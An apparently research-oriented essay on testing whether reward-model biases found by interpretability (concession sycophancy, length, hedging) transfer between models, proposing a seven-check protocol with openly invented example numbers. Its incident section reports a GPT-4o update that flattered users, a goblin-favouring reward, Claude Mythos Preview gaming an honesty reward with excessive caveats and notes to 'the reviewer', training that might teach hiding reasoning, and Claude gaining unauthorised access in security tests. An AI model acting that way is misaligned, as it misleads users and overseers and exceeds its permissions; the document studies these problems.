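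*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to SAE features inside the model under training. The reward was an automatic check on school maths problems, and the paper tracked three features over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with the reward indicated whether its activity would rise or fall, but not by how much. This method can show which features a reward favours even when the grader is a program, but it can't explain why a language-model grader favours them.

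### Do language-model judges have shortcuts of their own?

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to find out why a model's verdict as a judge can change with the requested answer format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

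The researchers used a form of attribution patching to find the connections between components that most affected the expected rating. Starting from a run on a prompt with the opposite correct rating, they restored these connections one group at a time. Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating for 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. They then traced the circuit for yes/no or similar labels on the same examples. The two circuits shared components in the middle and late layers, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator. They differed in the components near the output that convert the judgement into the requested format.

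To test this account, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations during a 5-star rating and copied them into a run that would normally end in "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to "Yes" for every pair from RewardBench, the task closest to reward modelling. In the other four models, it did so for 41%, 22%, 8% and 5% of pairs, with the last three figures based on 26 pairs or fewer. They think the output components in these models don't respond to the copied pattern, because pushing activations along a single direction still changes the ratings. They acknowledge that the shared components might instead store the judgement in a format-specific way. The account is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but much less certain for the other models.

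Sensitivity to format is an error in the judge, but it isn't a shortcut that rewards some property of the response. Feldhus and colleagues cite earlier behavioural work in which judges favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs, but they didn't trace those biases. If a length bias arises in the shared components, changing the answer format won't remove it.

The study also gives some evidence on whether findings transfer between model sizes. Ablating Gemma-3-12B's shared components cut its accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, whereas ablating the same number of random components cut it to 56%. Ablation caused no such drop in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, though it removed three components instead of seven. The components used to judge text in the smaller model apparently also support factual knowledge, so deleting such components would have quite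 different side effects in the two models.

### Size, data and retraining

Outsiders can already study Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an open reward model with 340 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the Skywork and ArmoRM models that Nadaf examined. The 72-billion-parameter model in *WorldPM* is newer but smaller. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the size of a current reward model in its accounts of what went wrong in training, so the size gap between open and production models is unknown. One of the few published figures for a company's preference model, 52 billion parameters, dates from the 2023 study of sycophancy.

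The companies don't give the number of human comparisons either, but they do say a little about where their data comes from. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and Reflection calibrated its generative reward models to human judgements. A thumbs-up rates a single response, whereas most open datasets contain paired comparisons. Users may also reward different things, since they see the answer as part of their own conversation.

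Production rewards also change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training, though it doesn't say how often it retrained a reward model. Reflection kept its helpfulness and safety training runs short so that it could adjust subjective criteria after human evaluations. For its office tasks, it revised rubrics and an "integrity judge" as audits revealed new ways for the model to cheat. An open reward model usually isn't updated after release, so it can keep a flaw that a developer would have fixed in production.

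The amount of optimisation differs too. Beam's reinforcement learning produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A strange phrase that appears once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times, giving training many chances to reward it. A test that picks the best of 64 answers would have less than a 0.01% chance of including it.

### When production rewards favoured the wrong thing

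In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update, which had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and small trials with users looked good.

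This explanation matters for transfer because it concerns the balance between rewards. If agreeing with the user lowers the main reward by 0.5 and raises the user-feedback reward by 1.0, the effect on the total depends on their weights. When the main reward has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, agreement lowers the total by 0.35. When the main reward has 60%, the same agreement raises the total by 0.1. Even a perfect analysis of one production reward model therefore wouldn't establish what the whole system rewards unless the researchers also knew the weights.

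A better-documented case is in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how OpenAI's models started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response of everything else. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The creature metaphors then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, and reusing the model's outputs as training examples probably reinforced them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training.

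Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 and changed the tasks involved. During a later freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks.

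Open reward models mostly penalise hedging, but Anthropic's honesty reward favours caveats, so anyone who assumed the open-model finding transferred would have predicted the wrong sign. This doesn't contradict the open-model results, because the two rewards serve different purposes, but it shows how little a reward model trained on general preferences can reveal about a specialised reward.

None of these three accounts mentions looking inside a reward model. OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing scores, and Anthropic noticed the caveats in the model's outputs. Anthropic says it is using interpretability to investigate why Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, but that work examines Claude rather than a reward model.

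### What outsiders cannot test

Without the weights, outsiders can't check whether a production reward model contains a given feature, how much that feature affects the score, or what removing it does. They usually can't test the model with minimal pairs either, because developers don't share the scores. A chatbot's behaviour is only indirect evidence about its reward model, since it also reflects other rewards, the demonstrations and the base model.

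Closed judges that anyone can pay to use are a partial exception. In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model during training, at a total cost of about $12. Researchers could test that judge with edited responses, because they know the rubric and can request a score, but they couldn't ablate its internal components.

A developer could settle the behavioural question without releasing any model weights. It could score a public set of minimal pairs with each reward signal and publish the differences as a share of that signal's typical gap between good and bad answers. It would also need to publish how much each signal counts towards the combined reward. For internal features, the developer could run the ablations itself and report the change in score alongside the change from ablating random directions. Outside evaluators could do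 the same work on the company's premises. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI, though it is unclear whether the evaluators will have access to reward models.

Developers could also publish the advantage each reward gives to traits such as agreement, caveats and markdown. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

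A sample of the exact text each grader receives would also help. Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide that reasoning. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the fault, which affected 8% of environments. If the inputs were drawn evenly from all environments, the chance that none came from an affected environment would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

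## Which checks are needed before a finding is trusted in another model?

Researchers can test whether a finding about one reward model holds in another, the target, in seven steps. The steps are ordered from least to most work, so little is wasted if the finding fails early. The first three need no access to the target's internals. The thresholds in the table are conventions, and researchers should set them before examining the target.

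| Check | Sense of transfer | What passes | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Fixes the sense | Some possible result in the target would refute it | A weak result passing for a strong one |
| 2. Count the property in the target's preference data | Same bias (prediction only) | Human choices lean the expected way, in held-out pairs too | Crediting the model's internals with what the data explain |
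| 3. Score minimal pairs | Same bias | Same sign and at least half the original effect on a common scale, on constructed and ordinary responses | Artefacts of odd prompts or of different score scales |
| 4. Find the feature afresh | Same feature | SAEs with different seeds lead to the same direction or space | Matching by label, or trusting an accident of one SAE |
| 5. Measure its reward weight | Same reward weight | Same sign and comparable size on the common scale | A shared feature with a different effect |
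| 6. Remove it | Same causal role | The bias shrinks by a similar share, and by far more than under random changes of equal size | Mistaking attribution for cause, or damage for an effect |
| 7. Select or train against the target | Whether the bias matters in use | The property becomes more common in the winning answers | Biases too weak or too rare to exploit |

For example, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) found sycophancy in their 7-billion-parameter reward model, which gave higher scores to responses that told users they were right and the assistant was wrong. Suppose a developer wants to know whether this holds in an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama and trained on other preferences. All numbers for this example are invented, for both models.

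### Stating the claim and counting

The claim "the target is sycophantic too" is too vague to test. A testable version has two parts. First, when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, the target reward model scores a reply higher if it concedes. Second, removing the target's concession feature cuts that bonus by a percentage at least half as large as in the source model. This claim needs checks 1 to 6 because it is about causal role. A claim about behaviour alone can skip checks 4 to 6.

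The word "wrongly" matters because a feature for concessions would also be active when a model concedes to a user who is right, which is good behaviour.

For the second check, the developer searches the target's training data for pairs in which only one response concedes, and labels each pair by whether the user's objection was correct. The last column uses the same calculation as the earlier one for links in the HH data.

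| User's objection | Pairs | Conceding response preferred | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 310 | +1.24 |
| Wrong | 200 | 80 | −0.41 |
| All | 600 | 390 | +0.62 |

A reward model should learn a bonus of about 0.62 points for every concession if it can't distinguish correct objections from wrong ones, and a penalty of about 0.41 for unwarranted concessions if it can. So the count alone isn't enough to predict whether the bias transfers, but it does show that the data and a reward model that doesn't check the facts would be enough to explain a bonus in check 3.

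This kind of count requires someone to know what to look for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that searches for the patterns itself. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the response has more than three bullet points". It writes each pattern as one line of Python that is true or false for any text, and a second language model checks the code. The program runs every pattern over the whole dataset and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that an association with a label at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance. Some of several hundred patterns will look significant by chance, so the program also limits the expected share of false discoveries, then repeats the test on the 30% of the data it had set aside. It keeps a pattern only if the odds ratio, meaning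 the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it, is at least 1.5 both times. A full run cost about $10, including the edited examples for a later causal test.

Ravuru and Srivastava mainly studied text classifiers, but they also ran the search on RewardBench 2. In the questions about staying on topic, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being a wrong answer. In maths, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being the correct answer. In the questions about precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

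These results show that a reward model could gain accuracy on RewardBench 2 by scoring long answers lower. They don't show what any reward model learned in training, because RewardBench 2 is a test set. If accuracy on RewardBench 2 drops slightly after a length feature is removed, some of the lost accuracy may have come from penalizing length rather than judging content.

The search can also miss the distinction that matters. In the example, a line of Python can find "you're right" in a response, but it can't determine whether the user was right. The search can also let noise through. One surviving pattern was that a response is more likely to be correct if it names a Harry Potter house, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to the topic of particular questions.

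Their main experiment shows why the protocol has to test each model as well as search the data. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same dataset, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns. When the researchers edited each pattern out of the text and measured the change in the prediction, they found that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. So two models with the same training data relied on different shortcuts, and this held across three training seeds. The test didn't show that either model depended on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0. That result is less certain, because the test had only 27 edited examples and, by the researchers' estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

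### Minimal pairs on ordinary text

For check 3, the developer writes conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer and proposes a wrong one, with three responses to each. The first only repeats the user's wrong answer. The second puts "You're right, I stand corrected" in front of it, and the third uses a neutral phrase of the same length and punctuation instead. The developer subtracts the neutral phrase's effect, since extra words and full stops can change a score by themselves.

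Constructed prompts like these can provoke behaviour that hardly occurs elsewhere, as "Thank you. No problem!" probably did, so the same test needs to be repeated on ordinary responses. *RewardExplainer* uses GPT-4o to make training data by adding the suspected shortcut to the rejected response with as few changes as possible, keeping its meaning and quality the same. The preferred response is left alone. A researcher can use the same method to measure a bias by scoring the rejected response before and after the rewrite.

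The rewrites need checking by hand. In an audit of 100 rewrites that an automatic judge had accepted, Ravuru and Srivastava's reviewer found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the intended pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also warn that a rewrite can't hold everything else in the text fixed. When GPT-4o adds a concession, it might also improve the prose, so some responses should get a control rewrite that changes only something neutral.

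### Putting two models on one scale

Comparing effects in raw points across reward models can mislead, because the models' score scales may differ as much as those of Skywork and ArmoRM do in Nadaf's comparison.

To compare an effect's size in two reward models, the developer scores the same preference pairs with both and subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's in each pair. The developer then divides each model's effect by s, the standard deviation of that model's differences. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 20 and adding 3 would not change this ratio, because the subtraction removes the 3 and the effect and s both become 20 times as large.

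With only five pairs, to keep the arithmetic short, the differences might be:

- source: 4, 0, 4, 0, 2, with a mean of 2 and s = 2
- target: 11, −1, −1, 11, 5, with a mean of 5 and s = 6

The concession bonus then compares as follows.

| Responses | Source, points | Source, ÷ 2 | Target, points | Target, ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | +1.0 | 0.50 | +1.8 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | +0.6 | 0.30 | +1.2 | 0.20 |

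The bias looks about twice as strong in the target when measured in raw points, but it is about two-thirds as strong on the common scale, which still passes.

The mean difference is a riskier unit than s because it approaches zero in a model that often prefers the rejected response, and dividing by it makes every effect look huge. The shared set should also contain few concessions, because otherwise the bias widens the spread and looks smaller than it is.

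The sign of a bias needs a separate test because it can reverse between models, as it did for length bias in Fein and colleagues' study. Their templates for length, hedging and agreement are easy to reuse.

### Finding the feature again and weighing it

For check 4, the developer trains SAEs on the target itself, ideally three with different random seeds, since two SAEs for the same model often share fewer than half of their features. The developer then runs a shared set of conversations through the target and looks for features active on concessions. The set should include near misses, such as "You're right-handed" or a story in which one character admits a mistake to another. If the two models split text into different tokens, activity is easier to compare per response than per token.

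In the example, the three SAEs give two, three and two such features. No single direction recurs in all three, but the spaces spanned by each SAE's features overlap almost completely, so the developer keeps the space. As a cross-check that involves no seed, the developer can compute the difference of means between conceding responses and matched responses without a concession, and see whether it lies mostly within that space. Mapping the direction from the source model with a linear map is optional, and a failure means little if the map's data covered concessions poorly.

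Check 5 measures how the feature affects the score in the target. Just before the scoring layer, the reward weight is w_r · d. Most usable SAEs sit in earlier layers, where w_r can be replaced by the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's activation, averaged over many responses:

weight ≈ average of (∇_h r · d)

Llama-type models divide the last activation by its overall size before they score it. The gradient also accounts for this step, but the product w_r · d leaves it out, even though Nadaf's library keeps it when running the model. If one model's activations are twice as large as the other's, a unit of feature activity changes its score by half as much, even when w_r · d is the same in both.

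Weights per unit of activity aren't comparable either, because each SAE has its own units. Multiplying each weight by the feature's typical activity and dividing by s puts them on a common scale. Suppose, for simplicity, that the space is one direction, and that the weight is +0.20 in the source, with a typical activity of 1.5, and +0.12 in the target, with a typical activity of 5. The contributions are 0.30 and 0.60 points, or 0.15 and 0.10 on the common scale. The signs match, and the target's contribution is again about two-thirds the size of the source's.

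### Removing the feature

A matching weight is only attribution, so in check 6 the developer removes the space from the target's activations and scores the ordinary pairs again. The bonus falls from 1.2 points to 0.7 (42%), compared with a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 (50%) in the source. The claim required a fall of at least 25%, so it passes, although more than half of the target's bonus comes from somewhere else.

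The comparison with random directions needs to match the size of the change. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 64 typically extends only about 64/√4,096 = 1 unit along a random direction. If it extends 10 units along the concession feature, removing the feature moves the activation ten times as far as removing a random direction does, which alone would make the feature look special. Armstrong and colleagues used control directions of equal magnitude when they steered models. The equivalent here is to move each activation 10 units in a random direction. In the example, the largest reduction in the bonus across 100 such changes is 4%.

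Random directions are still a weak control, because few of them resemble anything the model computes. A stronger control is to remove other SAE features that are about as active on the same responses.

Armstrong and colleagues also required a direction built in the target model itself to have an effect before they judged one carried over from another model. They excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests before any intervention. They later dropped Gemma-2-27B from the removal test because removing its own refusal direction made all of its answers repetitive. Removing a direction can damage a reward model too, but the damage is harder to see because the model still returns a score. The developer should therefore check that the scores of unrelated responses barely change.

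Nadaf's library includes a tool that measures how far an altered activation lies from those of ordinary preference data, scaled by how much activations normally vary in each direction. If a change has a large effect but also produces a very unusual activation, the disruption itself may be causing the effect.

A small effect can be misleading, because later layers may rebuild what was removed at an earlier one. Armstrong and colleagues took a refusal direction carried over from another model, estimated at one depth, and removed it from every layer of the target. This had 82% of the effect of removing the target's own direction. When they used a separate map and direction for each layer, the carried directions had 101% of the effect of the target's own layer-by-layer directions. A finding that seems to transfer only partly should therefore be tested again at several layers before anyone concludes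 that its causal role differs between the models.

### Does selection exploit the bias?

A bias can pass six checks and still be harmless if its effect is small compared with everything else that affects the score. The realistic test that needs the least compute is to use the target reward model to pick the best of many chatbot answers to each prompt.

The example's numbers can be used to predict how much picking the best of 64 answers should increase concessions. Suppose the chatbot concedes in 10% of its answers to wrong objections, and the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve. The target's bonus on ordinary responses is 0.20 standard deviations of score differences. This is about 0.28 standard deviations of single scores, because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score. Picking the best of 64 should then raise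 the share of concessions from 10% to about 17%, or to about 14% with the feature removed. If the real figure were 40%, concessions would have to be correlated with something else that the target rewards.

This is why it is important to compare the reward model's choices from the same 64 answers with and without the feature. Fein and colleagues did this for their length correction, building the probe from 293 prompts and testing it on 512 others. For hedging, they used a version that took even less work. They collected the RewardBench 2 responses on which the original and corrected reward models disagreed, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed. The responses chosen by the corrected models expressed more uncertainty, as intended.

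If the chatbot concedes too rarely for most sets of 64 answers to contain a concession, the developer has to train the chatbot against the reward model instead. A failed training run could hide the bias, so the chatbot should come from the same line of models as the reward model, as Malik and colleagues' results suggest.

Even a finding that passes every check has been shown to hold only for the text tested. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers five reward models and several benchmarks. The most useful corrections varied with both the reward model and the benchmark, and one fixed correction worked less well than choosing a correction for each dataset. A developer who wants to delete the concession feature should repeat the last two checks on the kind of conversation the reward model will be used for.

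### How many models does a claim need?

When a claim is about a single target model, the sample size is the number of prompts, so 500 prompts give a more reliable answer than 50. But researchers often want to claim that a finding holds in Llama-based reward models, or in larger ones. For a claim like that, each model counts as only one observation, however many prompts it is tested on.

Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models on 54 prompts. That makes 540 combinations of model and prompt, but only ten observations about how base models differ. The standard error of an average over M models with P prompts each is roughly

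√(a²/M + b²/(M·P))

where a is how much models differ from one another and b is how much results vary between prompts within a model. Say a is 0.3 and b is 0.6. The standard error is then 0.098. Treating the 540 results as independent would give 0.029, which is less than a third of that. Doubling the number of prompts lowers the correct figure only to 0.097, while doubling the number of models lowers it to 0.070.

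Christian and colleagues' main statistical model groups results by reward model, but their follow-up tests are harder to interpret. With four models built on Gemma and six on Llama, there are only 210 ways to assign those labels. A test that reshuffles the labels of whole models therefore can't give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The paper reports values below 0.001 for several moral foundations, so those tests must have reshuffled something smaller, probably combinations of model and prompt. The results may well be right, but these p-values overstate how much ten models can show about all reward models built on Gemma or Llama.

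The same problem affects comparisons between pairs of models. Armstrong and colleagues' 110 ordered pairs came from only 11 models, so each model appeared in 20 pairs. They therefore computed their intervals by repeatedly drawing 11 models at random with replacement and weighting each pair by how often its two models were drawn. These intervals were two to three times as wide as intervals that treat the pairs as independent. Shrinking a sample by a factor of four to nine widens an interval by the same amount, so the 110 pairs gave about as much information as 12 to 28 independent pairs.

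Counts of successes also need caution. If a finding holds in five out of five target models, it could still hold in as few as 55% of such models, because at that rate five successes out of five would occur about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ten out of ten raises this bound to 74%. Both figures assume that the target models are unrelated, which is not true of several reward models from one developer.

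### Separating size, base model and data

If the concession bonus had failed to transfer in the example, the developer wouldn't know why, because the target model differs from the source in size, base model and data. Finding the cause would require a set of reward models trained for that purpose.

One workable design uses two base families, Llama and Qwen2.5, at three sizes of roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It trains each of the six base models on two preference datasets, such as HH and Skywork. Because the amount of data affects how much of the base model's bias remains after training, both datasets should be cut to the same number of pairs, with any shared pairs removed. Three training seeds for each of the 12 combinations make 36 reward models. Running check 3 on all of them with the same pairs gives one number per model on the common scale.

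| Difference found | What it would mean for the concession bonus |
|---|---|
| Between datasets | The bias comes from the preferences, and counting them should predict it elsewhere |
| Between base families | Reward models inherit some of it, so a new base model needs a new test |
| Between sizes | It grows or shrinks with scale, and the trend gives some basis for a guess about larger models |
| Base × data | One dataset overrides what a base model brings along, and the other doesn't |
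| Size × data | Larger models learn the exceptions, but only where the data contain them |
| Base × size | The trend with size in one family can't be extended to the other |
| All three together | No result holds outside the exact combination tested |
| Between seeds only | The original finding may have been an accident of one training run |

The other rows should be judged against the last one. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between the two datasets compares 18 models with 18 and has a standard error of 0.33σ. The base × data interaction is a difference between two differences, each comparing 9 models with 9, and has a standard error of 0.67σ. An interaction therefore has to be twice as large as a main effect to be as easy to detect, and a small study that reports no interaction has often failed to detect one that exists.

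Interactions are quite likely. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models provide an example with general accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' table of RewardBench 2 scores, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raises the Llama-based model from 74.7% to 84.1%, a gain of 9.4 points. Going from 4 to 8 billion raises the Qwen-based model from 75.5% to 78.4%, a gain of 2.9. The average gain of about 6 points describes neither family. (These scores weight six skills equally, which probably explains why they give the larger Llama model less than the 89.4% in Fein and colleagues' study.)

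Those four models are also the easiest substitute for the full design, since anyone can download them. But they share one training recipe, so comparing them can't show whether the data has an effect, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether a gap of a few points is noise.

Training four new models is another option. With two bases, two sizes and two datasets there are eight combinations, and the developer could train only these four:

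- small Llama on HH
- large Llama on Skywork
- small Qwen on Skywork
- large Qwen on HH

Each factor still gets a comparison of two models with two. However, the comparison between datasets now sets small Llama and large Qwen against the other two models, and that same comparison would reveal a base × size interaction. If the two HH models showed a stronger concession bonus, the data could be responsible, or the bonus could shrink with size in Llama and grow with size in Qwen. The Skywork figures are a reason not to dismiss the second explanation.

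It is usually better to drop the middle size, keep all eight remaining combinations, and train two seeds of each. This takes 16 models instead of 36, but it can't show whether a trend with size is nonlinear. Training SAEs takes much more compute than scoring pairs, so checks 4 to 6 can be limited to the combinations whose behaviour differs most.

Even the full design covers only two base families, Llama and Qwen. It can establish whether the two agree, but it provides only two observations about base models in general.
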